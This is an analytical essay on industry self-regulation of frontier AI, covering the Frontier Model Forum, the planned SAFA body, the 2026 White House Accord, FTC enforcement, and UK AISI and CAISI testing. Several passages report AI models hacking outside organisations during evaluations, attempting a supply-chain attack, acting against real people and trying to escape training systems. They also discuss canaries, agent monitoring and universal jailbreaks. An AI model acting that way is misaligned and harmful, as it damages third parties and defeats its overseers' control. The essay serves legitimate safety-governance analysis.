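# Industry self-regulation of frontier AI and what governments can do to shape it

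## What an industry self-regulatory body is and what governments can give it

Industry self-regulation means that companies in an industry jointly write rules for themselves and check that members follow them. American stockbrokers and nuclear plant operators both run bodies that do this. The companies that train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have so far built only parts of such a body. The rules for frontier AI concern safety: which tests a frontier developer (or "lab") runs on a model before releasing it, who sees the results, and what happens when the results are bad.

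A government can write such rules itself, or it can let an industry body write them and use money, purchasing and law to influence that body. The United States has recently tried a looser approach than either. Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December they agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and planned to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*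 (2026).

### Four kinds of body

Organisations called "industry bodies" have very different powers, and much of the disagreement about frontier AI arises because people have different kinds of body in mind.

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Members, usually as guidance | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | Members, through dues |
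| Technical standards body | Committees of experts from companies and often from government, universities and civil society | Users of the standard, or separate certifiers | Nobody, though customers can refuse a product that does not conform | Participants, buyers of the documents, sometimes governments |
| Certifier | Somebody else, usually a standards body or a government | The certifier | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing a certificate | Usually the company under examination |
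| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | The SRO, with an agency's approval if it is supervised | The SRO's own examiners | The SRO, through fines, suspension or expulsion | Members, through fees |

A trade association pursues its members' shared interests. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the safety association that leading labs founded in 2023, is closest to this type, although it also coordinates work on managing risk. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who once worked in the White House budget office, calls it a "proto-SRO". In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), he writes that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

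Technical standards bodies produce agreed ways of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes technical standards, such as a common procedure for testing reliability, from management standards, which set out how an organisation should run its processes. Both are more specific than the many statements of AI principles, in which a promise to be "accountable" gives engineers very little guidance on what to do. Some standards bodies are consortia consisting mostly of companies, while others also include civil society and academics. Adoption of their standards is voluntary in either case. ASTM International, a non-profit founded in 1898, describes its standards as strictly voluntary, but in 2016 its technical committees included more than 1,400 people from federal agencies.

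A certifier checks a product or a company against a standard. The US government calls this kind of work conformity assessment. Circular A-119, a policy document from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB 2016), uses the term for testing, inspection and certification, but also for a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms. So a claim that somebody has "assessed" a model may rest only on the developer's word. In the AI debate, an outside checker is usually called a verifier, meaning a private organisation that examines a developer against safety standards. Some US bills call it an independent verification organisation.

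A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes rules for its industry, checks whether members follow them and punishes those that don't. A supervised SRO answers to a government agency that can approve, reject or change its decisions, as the Securities and Exchange Commission can for FINRA, the brokers' body. Supervision is common but not essential. Thomas notes that the nuclear operators' organisation has none.

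All of these bodies risk capture, which means serving the companies they oversee instead of the public. The last column of the table is a fair guide to where the risk comes from. A certifier that refuses to certify a client may lose that client, and an SRO with few members depends on each of them for its budget.

### What a government can give, and what it changes

Suppose a lab called Marlow has a new model ready. Marlow belongs to an industry body whose members have promised to give outside specialists six weeks to test each model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. The tests cost $10 million, and during the six weeks a rival that skips them takes customers worth $60 million to Marlow. A reputation for care brings in $20 million. Keeping the promise therefore leaves Marlow $50 million worse off, and managers who look only at the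 money will break it. The figures are made up, but they show which part of the sum each government measure changes.

Recognition is an official statement that a private body, code or certificate meets set criteria. It might raise Marlow's gain in reputation from $20 million to $30 million, because customers who could not tell a serious code from a slogan could now rely on the government's judgment. Marlow would still be $40 million short. Recognition on its own is easy to give but probably too weak to change a release date.

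Funding has more effect on what the code contains than on whether Marlow follows it. If the body is funded by dues from five labs, Marlow can threaten to leave when it dislikes a draft. A public grant pays the people who write the tests whether or not Marlow likes their work. Technical help reduces the costs directly. If government specialists do half the work and the testing takes three weeks instead of six, the bill falls to $5 million, the lost business to $30 million, and the shortfall to $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump added a voluntary process for developers to submit new models to federal cybersecurity agencies for review (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

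Governments can close the gap entirely through preference in procurement. If a federal department offers a contract worth $80 million to Marlow, open only to models that have passed the body's tests, Marlow ends up $30 million better off by keeping the code. The federal government already uses its purchasing to shape language models, though for a different purpose. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that an executive order of July 2025 limits federal purchases to models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies their instructions. Purchasing rules could support a safety code in the same way, and Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) proposes benchmarks tied to procurement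 as one way for federal bodies to reinforce self-regulation. Such rules would not influence a lab that has no interest in government contracts.

Under deemed status, a private body's approval counts as meeting a government requirement. This is valuable only where a requirement already exists. If the law obliges Marlow to pass an official review that costs it $55 million in fees and delay, and the body's certificate counts as a pass, Marlow avoids that expense and gains $5 million after the cost of following the code.

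A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that follows an approved standard or programme. Suppose Marlow faces a 3% chance of an accident that would bring $4 billion in damages, an expected loss of $120 million. A safe harbour that halves its liability is worth $60 million, enough to persuade it to follow the standard. A writer in The Dispatch describes this arrangement as private oversight as the carrot and the courts as the stick. But a protected company has less to lose from an accident, so a safe harbour attached to a weak standard may leave the public worse off than no standard at all. And Thomas argues that labs already discount the largest liabilities because the damages from a catastrophe would exceed anything they could pay. Protection from those liabilities would therefore be worth little to Marlow.

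Marlow loses the $60 million in custom only because its rival does not wait. If every lab agreed to wait six weeks, Marlow would spend $10 million, gain $20 million and gladly follow the code. But competitors who agree on when to release their products may be breaking competition law, and Marlow's lawyers will probably advise against it unless the government grants some protection. Even then, the protection would not force labs to honour the agreement, and the first to release early could still take the others' customers.

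A legislature can address this problem by delegating power to bind, which means making membership compulsory and letting the body fine members or suspend their models. Faced with a $100 million fine, Marlow waits, and so does the rival, so honest members are no longer at a disadvantage. In practice, this power is limited for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. The body can order Marlow to switch off a model on Marlow's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

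Finally, a government can threaten to regulate if the body fails. Suppose a statute would cost Marlow $300 million, and its managers think breaking the code would raise the chance of one by 20 percentage points. Breaking the code then has an expected cost of $60 million, so Marlow complies. If they think one lab's breach would raise the chance by only 5 points, the expected cost is $15 million and Marlow doesn't comply. Marlow alone would keep the profit from the breach, although the other labs would also bear the cost of the statute. Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, holds that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force when the companies signed it. This motive also worries critics. Fathom's *What Markets Can and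 Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that voluntary schemes can reduce political support for binding rules while creating an appearance of accountability. If that happens, the threat of regulation weakens just when it is needed to keep companies compliant.

### The American preference for private standards

Several of these measures are already ordinary federal practice outside AI. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult these bodies, and must take part in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agencies' missions and budgets. An agency may decline to use a private standard if using it would be inconsistent with law or "otherwise impractical", but the agency's head must then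 send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Act codified a policy from OMB's earlier Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016.

Not every private club qualifies. OMB asks for five attributes in the process by which a body makes its standards:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination;
- balance, with no single interest dominating the decisions;
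- due process, including published procedures and time to review drafts;
- an impartial appeals process;
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

A body that three frontier developers controlled would have trouble with the second of these. OMB would still let agencies use its standards where no suitable consensus standard exists, but the body would lose the legal preference. A government could reasonably ask for wider participation in return for that preference. OMB also excludes institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard, so a pledge to behave responsibly could not count. A documented procedure for testing models could count, because Congress included "related management systems practices" in its definition.

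The circular lets agencies give grants, pay for memberships, host meetings, run cooperative tests and send staff who vote and even chair committees. Their participation is not endorsement, so recognition is a separate step. The circular also says that an agency should not develop its own standard if a body is likely to publish a suitable one in time. OMB encourages agencies to consider private conformity assessment alongside official checks or in place of them, which comes close to deemed status.

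The Act and the circular are instructions to agencies, so they don't bind companies directly. A voluntary standard becomes compulsory only when an agency writes it into a regulation or a contract, often by citing it. To regulate, the agency needs power over the subject, and OMB leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the agency. That power is patchy in AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the existing requirements for entering the market haphazard: cloud services that hold federal data need FedRAMP certification, but nothing similar covers the sector at large. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that works most closely with standards bodies, has no regulatory powers, as the policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*. For now, the 1995 policy probably gives the government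 more influence over what it buys from frontier developers than over what they release to everyone else.

The Trump administration wants to continue this approach. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). Mueller and Yoo make the academic case for this preference. They concede that private standards are non-binding and open to capture, but argue that these standards should be compared with regulation as it works in practice, which has its own faults, rather than with an ideal regulator.

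### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Gavoor places private governance on a spectrum from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions. The five competing positions in the debate on frontier AI all fit on this spectrum if it is extended to include government rule-writing.

At one end, companies set and check their own standards and the state stays out, which is how SAFA's founders reportedly planned to begin. In the next arrangement, the government convenes the companies, funds the work and tests models, but compels nobody. A supervised SRO is a step further. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one and reports that Google has put forward its own version, called "FARO". The next step is competing private verifiers licensed by the government, as proposed in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*. On Thomas's account of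 that scheme, the public side sets the outcomes and a developer needs a licensed auditor's approval before deployment. At the far end, the government writes and enforces the rules itself, perhaps with a power like that of the US Food and Drug Administration to keep a product off the market until it approves it.

The order is less clear in the middle of the line. Supervised SROs and licensed verifiers are both forms of co-regulation, in which law sets the duty and a private body or code supplies the detail. Verifiers are closer to direct regulation here because the government decides what they must achieve, whereas an SRO's members draft the rules and an agency reviews them. But California's SB-813 bill would reward developers for using licensed verifiers without requiring them to, which would leave developers freer than a compulsory SRO would.

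Frontier AI fits awkwardly into self-regulatory arrangements developed for other industries. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000, so a single company's refusal or influence would matter far more. The technology also changes quickly. OMB suggests that agencies review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, but GPT-4 came out less than three years after GPT-3. Much of what an examiner would need to know, from training data to safety evaluation results, is proprietary or exists only as the working knowledge of the lab's staff.

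## The case for companies setting and checking their own standards

The Trump administration wants frontier AI companies to police themselves. President Trump has spoken of "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On the day the six companies signed the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also support the Accord but have reservations about how little it settles.

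### Expertise, speed and the missing statute

The first argument for self-regulation is that the people who run the models know them best, so they should write the tests. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Its staff found this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A government inspector would have needed Anthropic's logs, and probably its engineers, to do the same work. People in the industry also doubt that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the expertise and money to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

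Companies are closest to the evidence, but this is a better argument for letting them write standards than for letting them check their own compliance, because they may not look for that evidence or publish it. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, and Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

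Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Ten weeks later, the Accord's signatories promised controls to stop their models from hacking other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this wording to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A federal agency usually needs far longer to propose a rule, take comments and publish a final version. Cato's writers value this flexibility because rules written in advance tend to become too prescriptive. So far the signatories have only stated an intention, and they have until the end of January to set minimum standards for these controls. If they meet that deadline, the process will have taken about six months from incident to standard, which is still fast for regulation.

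The third argument is that some standard now is better than a statute that never passes. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, including a commitment to red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). More than three years later, no federal statute had replaced them, and Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that shares many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

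State laws weaken this argument. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of them that require transparency plans and incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. So by 2026, at least the developers that those states can reach had legal obligations even if they made no promises of their own.

Cato's writers also defend the Accord's approach to audits, in which each company chooses its own outside auditor, who needs no government licence. They argue that a specialist can then start looking for faults before anyone is hurt, without waiting for an agency to set up a licensing scheme. If an accident does happen, a court could use the audit record to judge whether the company was reckless or had genuinely missed the risk. I think this is the most useful part of their case, because it connects self-regulation to courts that already exist. But the auditors, like any certifier, have a reason to keep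 the client happy.

Some supporters of self-policing don't want a joint body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and holds that each company should answer for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. This approach avoids the charge of forming a "cartel", which the head of the Canadian company Cohere has made against the largest American labs. But it loses the main benefit of a shared standard, because Marlow's rival could still skip the tests.

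### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum just after the White House commitments of July 2023, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six members did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Forum mostly produces research and guidance. In October 2023 it announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the founding companies and philanthropists for independent research, including on how to test models. In 2025 it published technical reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. These reports describe how larger labs work, which is useful to smaller labs even if nobody is obliged to follow the same practices.

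The Forum's information-sharing agreement probably has more direct practical value. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one lab finds a wording that gets past its model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the same wording may work on a competitor's model. The agreement gives the lab an established way to warn the competitor before anyone publishes it. Each member gains from receiving warnings, so sharing them needs less enforcement than a promise to delay a release.

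The Forum can do little to secure its members' cooperation when cooperating would require sacrifices. Members can ignore its technical reports without being fined, and they can leave if they dislike its direction. Three of its four founders have since started planning a separate body with a larger role in testing and auditing, which suggests they don't expect the Forum to do that work in its present form.

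### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that began with a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details are less certain because they come from a report that The Information published on 24 September, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that her outlet had not verified the report.

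A Chinese financial news site also covered the same report. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The last task could matter a great deal, because "We test our models for dangerous capabilities" can describe a week of work or three months of it. With a common standard, customers and auditors would know which to expect.

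The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how SAFA would apply its standards to a company that declined to join.

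The same problem arises with members. SAFA's founders modeled it on FINRA, the brokers' body, but Stan reports that they have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA can punish brokers effectively because federal law makes most of them join. SAFA could write penalties into a membership contract, but a lab facing a large one could resign at the end of its term. Without a law behind it, SAFA would probably have no stronger sanction than announcing publicly that a member had failed to comply.

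Google, Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for one, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further. SAFA's founders turned to self-regulation only after their first choice had failed, so SAFA is weaker evidence that the leading labs think they can manage without the state. They had wanted a joint body to be supervised. Meta opposes supervision and doesn't want a joint body either.

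The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had discussed candidates to lead it, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. As of 4 December 2026, no launch appears to have been confirmed.

### The Accord and its deadlines

The Accord has made more visible progress. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They include two companies that opposed a federal body, but not Microsoft, a founder of the Forum. The table lists the four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), beside the 3 December dates that CNA reported.

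| Commitment | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust" internal controls that monitor models and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What counts as robust |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that faults are fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 | Which tests the auditor uses |
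| An independent board committee that receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The dates are an improvement on the text the companies signed in September, which let each start whenever it liked. By January, anyone will be able to ask a signatory for the name of its auditor. It is less clear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

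The auditor's task is also narrow. The signatories promised independent assessments of whether their controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. Suppose one lab has software that reads every action its AI agents take and immediately blocks suspicious ones, while another has staff who review 1% of the actions once a week. Both systems could operate as intended, so both labs could pass, although the second wouldn't catch most break-ins until long after they had happened. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish standards, and they would have to use those meetings to agree on what the controls should achieve and how to test them.

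None of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. By contrast, companies promised in 2023 to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations, according to Akin Gump. Cato's writers expect audits to assure the public that labs maintain high standards of care, but unpublished audit reports can give the public little assurance.

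They themselves have doubts about who the Accord leaves out. A new frontier lab could appear at any time and ignore it. Courts might eventually treat the Accord as industry custom and judge non-signatories by it, but this would take years of litigation. Smaller companies also had no part in writing standards that may later govern them.

One signatory already considers voluntary measures insufficient. Around the start of December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). Supporters of self-regulation expect this kind of restraint from companies. But in the same essay, KTVU reported, he asked for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license.

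### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has set up a task force to track the Accord and recommend what comes next. Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to submit recommendations, according to MeriTalk (2026). Stan (2026) counts the 120 days from 15 October, when the force adopted its charter, so the deadline is either 1 or 12 February 2027. Both dates fall just after the last of the Accord's deadlines, so the force will be able to see which companies met those deadlines before it reports.

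Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. He and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches and other failures. The force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

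Clayton has publicly suggested going beyond self-policing. After learning that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, he cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting. He said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". A reporting duty would be compatible with company-written standards, since the government would learn of failures without deciding how to prevent them. It would also mean that the administration no longer trusted companies to report failures voluntarily.

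### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable once a company makes it in public. Cato's writers argue on this basis that the Accord gives the government "enough teeth to punish bad actors". That power lies with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under FTC policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive.

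The FTC has used this power on voluntary schemes before. For example, it brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Those cases were simple because there was a list of participants to check the claims against.

Suppose Marlow states on its website that outside specialists test every model for six weeks before release, and then releases one after two weeks. The statement is false, anyone can show this from the dates, and business customers may well have relied on it. If Marlow had promised "robust" testing instead, the FTC would have to prove that two weeks was not robust, and Marlow would find experts to testify that it was. Marlow could also argue that "robust" was puffery, which courts recognise as a boast so general that no reasonable customer would rely on it.

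By this test, the Accord's promises vary widely. A signatory that claims to have an external auditor in January and has none would be in obvious trouble. It would be harder to make a case over a board committee that fails to meet by 31 January, because the companies only said they would "aim" for that date. The promise of robust controls is the hardest to enforce, although it matters most for safety. Even a serious break-in by a model would not prove that a lab had broken this promise, since reasonable controls can fail. Cato's writers themselves ask which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust.

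More detailed standards would help, because if the signatories publish their minimum standards and state that they follow them, the FTC can compare that statement with what they do. SAFA's planned guidance on existing promises could serve the same purpose. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, so a lab that advertised a successful audit would need evidence for that claim. But the threat of enforcement gives each lab's lawyers a reason to keep public promises vague. A lab can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, and this kind of enforcement doesn't reach companies that never made the promise.

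The penalties are also weak at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order that forbids further deception, and it can seek fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook came under such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it. Marlow, which saves $50 million by skipping its tests, might accept the order and the bad publicity the first time, but it would have to be much more careful afterwards. Shareholders may add to the pressure on some labs, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about important facts. Anthropic, for example, sold shares to the public in November 2026.

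The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. This makes enforcement more plausible, but it also gives the executive branch wide discretion over companies that have no clear standard to meet. Cato's writers ask whether a good audit would protect a lab from legal action, and whether the government might punish a lab in other ways, such as using export controls to keep its models off the market. They think this uncertainty could be abused. A lab in a dispute with the White House could face an investigation over the word "robust" while a competitor with similar controls did not.

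## The case for government that convenes, funds and tests

Some people who want companies to write the safety rules doubt that companies can do all the work those rules require. They want government to bring the labs together, fund research on measurement, test models securely and share what its intelligence services know. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes closest to filling this role. It tests frontier models with their developers' agreement but does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

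### What companies lack

Each lab has reason to distrust a standard that a competitor drafted, and the public has reason to distrust one that the labs drafted together. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry can pay for and staff most of what is missing but cannot supply its own neutral convener. Nguyen has done this kind of work at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Tabassi at NIST, the federal standards agency. The supervised body that the three are designing goes further than the British approach, but their point about convening applies to both.

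They also want to control what industry money pays for. Labs could fund shared testing equipment, but no money from an AI company should influence the definitions of "safe" and "tested". For example, five labs could pay for software that runs the same hacking test on every model, while a public grant pays the researchers who decide which score is dangerous. A lab could then delay the software by withdrawing its money, but it could not buy an easier pass mark.

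Governments spend very different amounts on this work. The UK's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and its American equivalent has $10 million, according to an opinion column, Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog*. Some of the British spending also helps testers elsewhere, because the institute publishes much of its testing software and a playbook for organisations that want to build their own version. Research money helps most where nobody yet knows the right method, and more of it would do little where experts agree on a practice but companies have failed to carry it out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates these two kinds of problem.

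The AI Security Institute argues that state testers can also use national security information in their tests. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary lab from earlier, checks whether its model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Intelligence analysts may know that a terrorist group has already grown it but has not managed to turn it into a powder. A government tester could add questions about powders and tell Marlow only how the model scored. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances pass on such knowledge without writing the tests itself. They also propose agreeing in advance which results are public, which go only to the lab and which are classified.

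Governments have also found secure testing difficult. Testers often work with versions of a model that lack the usual safeguards, and such a model can do damage if it gets out. The AI Security Institute has reported that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). On 1 October 2026 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A public laboratory may have better access to security specialists, but AI developers have good reason to ask how it will contain their models.

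The British government credits this work with some results. UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still broke every system they tried. UK AISI was helping companies strengthen their safeguards during this period, but the companies also had their own reasons to improve them, so it is hard to say how much of the roughly 40-fold gain came from the institute.

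### UK AISI's proposal of October 2026

The fullest statement of this position is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026). It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. Many existing practices concern release, when a lab tests a finished model and decides whether to sell it. If an agent breaks into another company's systems during training, the harm comes before that decision. The institute therefore calls for new practices and controls that also cover development.

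The institute offers to work these out with developers and other technical authorities, including its American counterpart, and hopes the results will feed into formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so anyway, but the statement may make engineers more willing to tell it about their failures. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) took a similar approach, encouraging labs to publish their safety policies before the first international AI summit. The new proposal asks for more detailed work, on how labs should run their training and testing.

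Four days later, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave an example of what such practices might look like. They published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. If a malicious web page tricks Marlow's agent into emailing a stranger, they treat the action as instructed, since an adversary asked for it. If the agent sends the email on its own initiative, against Marlow's rules, that could count as a control incident. A shared definition makes it possible to compare incident counts across labs.

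The practices are fairly specific. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the practices, agents should reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that the lab monitors. The practices also call for labs to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and to share incidents and near-misses with the government.

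At least one lab has gone further on its own. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also describes having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems to test the barriers. OpenAI attributes these changes to its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and does not credit government guidance. This fits the view that companies are best placed to invent safety practices. If so, government guidance would be most useful for spreading those practices to labs that have not had a similar incident.

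### From shared practice to formal standard

A practice must be defined much more precisely before it can serve as a standard. The American list suggests planting canaries, which are files or passwords that no agent should touch. If an agent uses one, the lab knows the agent has left its permitted area. Marlow and a rival could both truthfully say they use canaries, even if Marlow's alarm stops the agent within a minute and the rival's sends an email that staff read the next morning.

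UK AISI could run the same escape test at both labs and compare how far the agents got. It could then publish guidance on where to put canaries and how quickly to respond, and revise that guidance after other labs try it. The American agencies already do some of this. An industry consortium attached to NIST gave the agencies feedback on their ten practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

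Next, somebody has to turn the advice into a requirement that an outsider can check, such as "The alarm halts the agent within 60 seconds in at least 95 of 100 trials." The text must also describe the trial precisely enough that two testers get the same result. Government testers have not reached this point even among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

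The draft can then go to a standards body. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a committee of national delegations circulates drafts, answers objections and votes. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. The process usually takes about three years. After publication, certifiers can check whether labs meet the standard. It stays voluntary unless a contract or a law cites it.

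Three years is a long time in frontier AI, but standards can be developed faster. The British government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI issued a technical specification based on it that April, followed by a formal European standard. The code covered familiar matters such as protecting data and keeping track of software, on which security engineers already largely agreed. Containing an agent that is trying to escape is a newer problem, so agreement will probably take longer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model may mean little after the next update.

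### CAISI and the executive order of June 2026

The American counterpart to UK AISI is a small centre inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most people still know it as CAISI.

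Under its voluntary agreements, CAISI examines models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such reviews in May 2026. Once an open-weight model is public, CAISI can also test it without anyone's permission. CAISI and UK AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 this way, which trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

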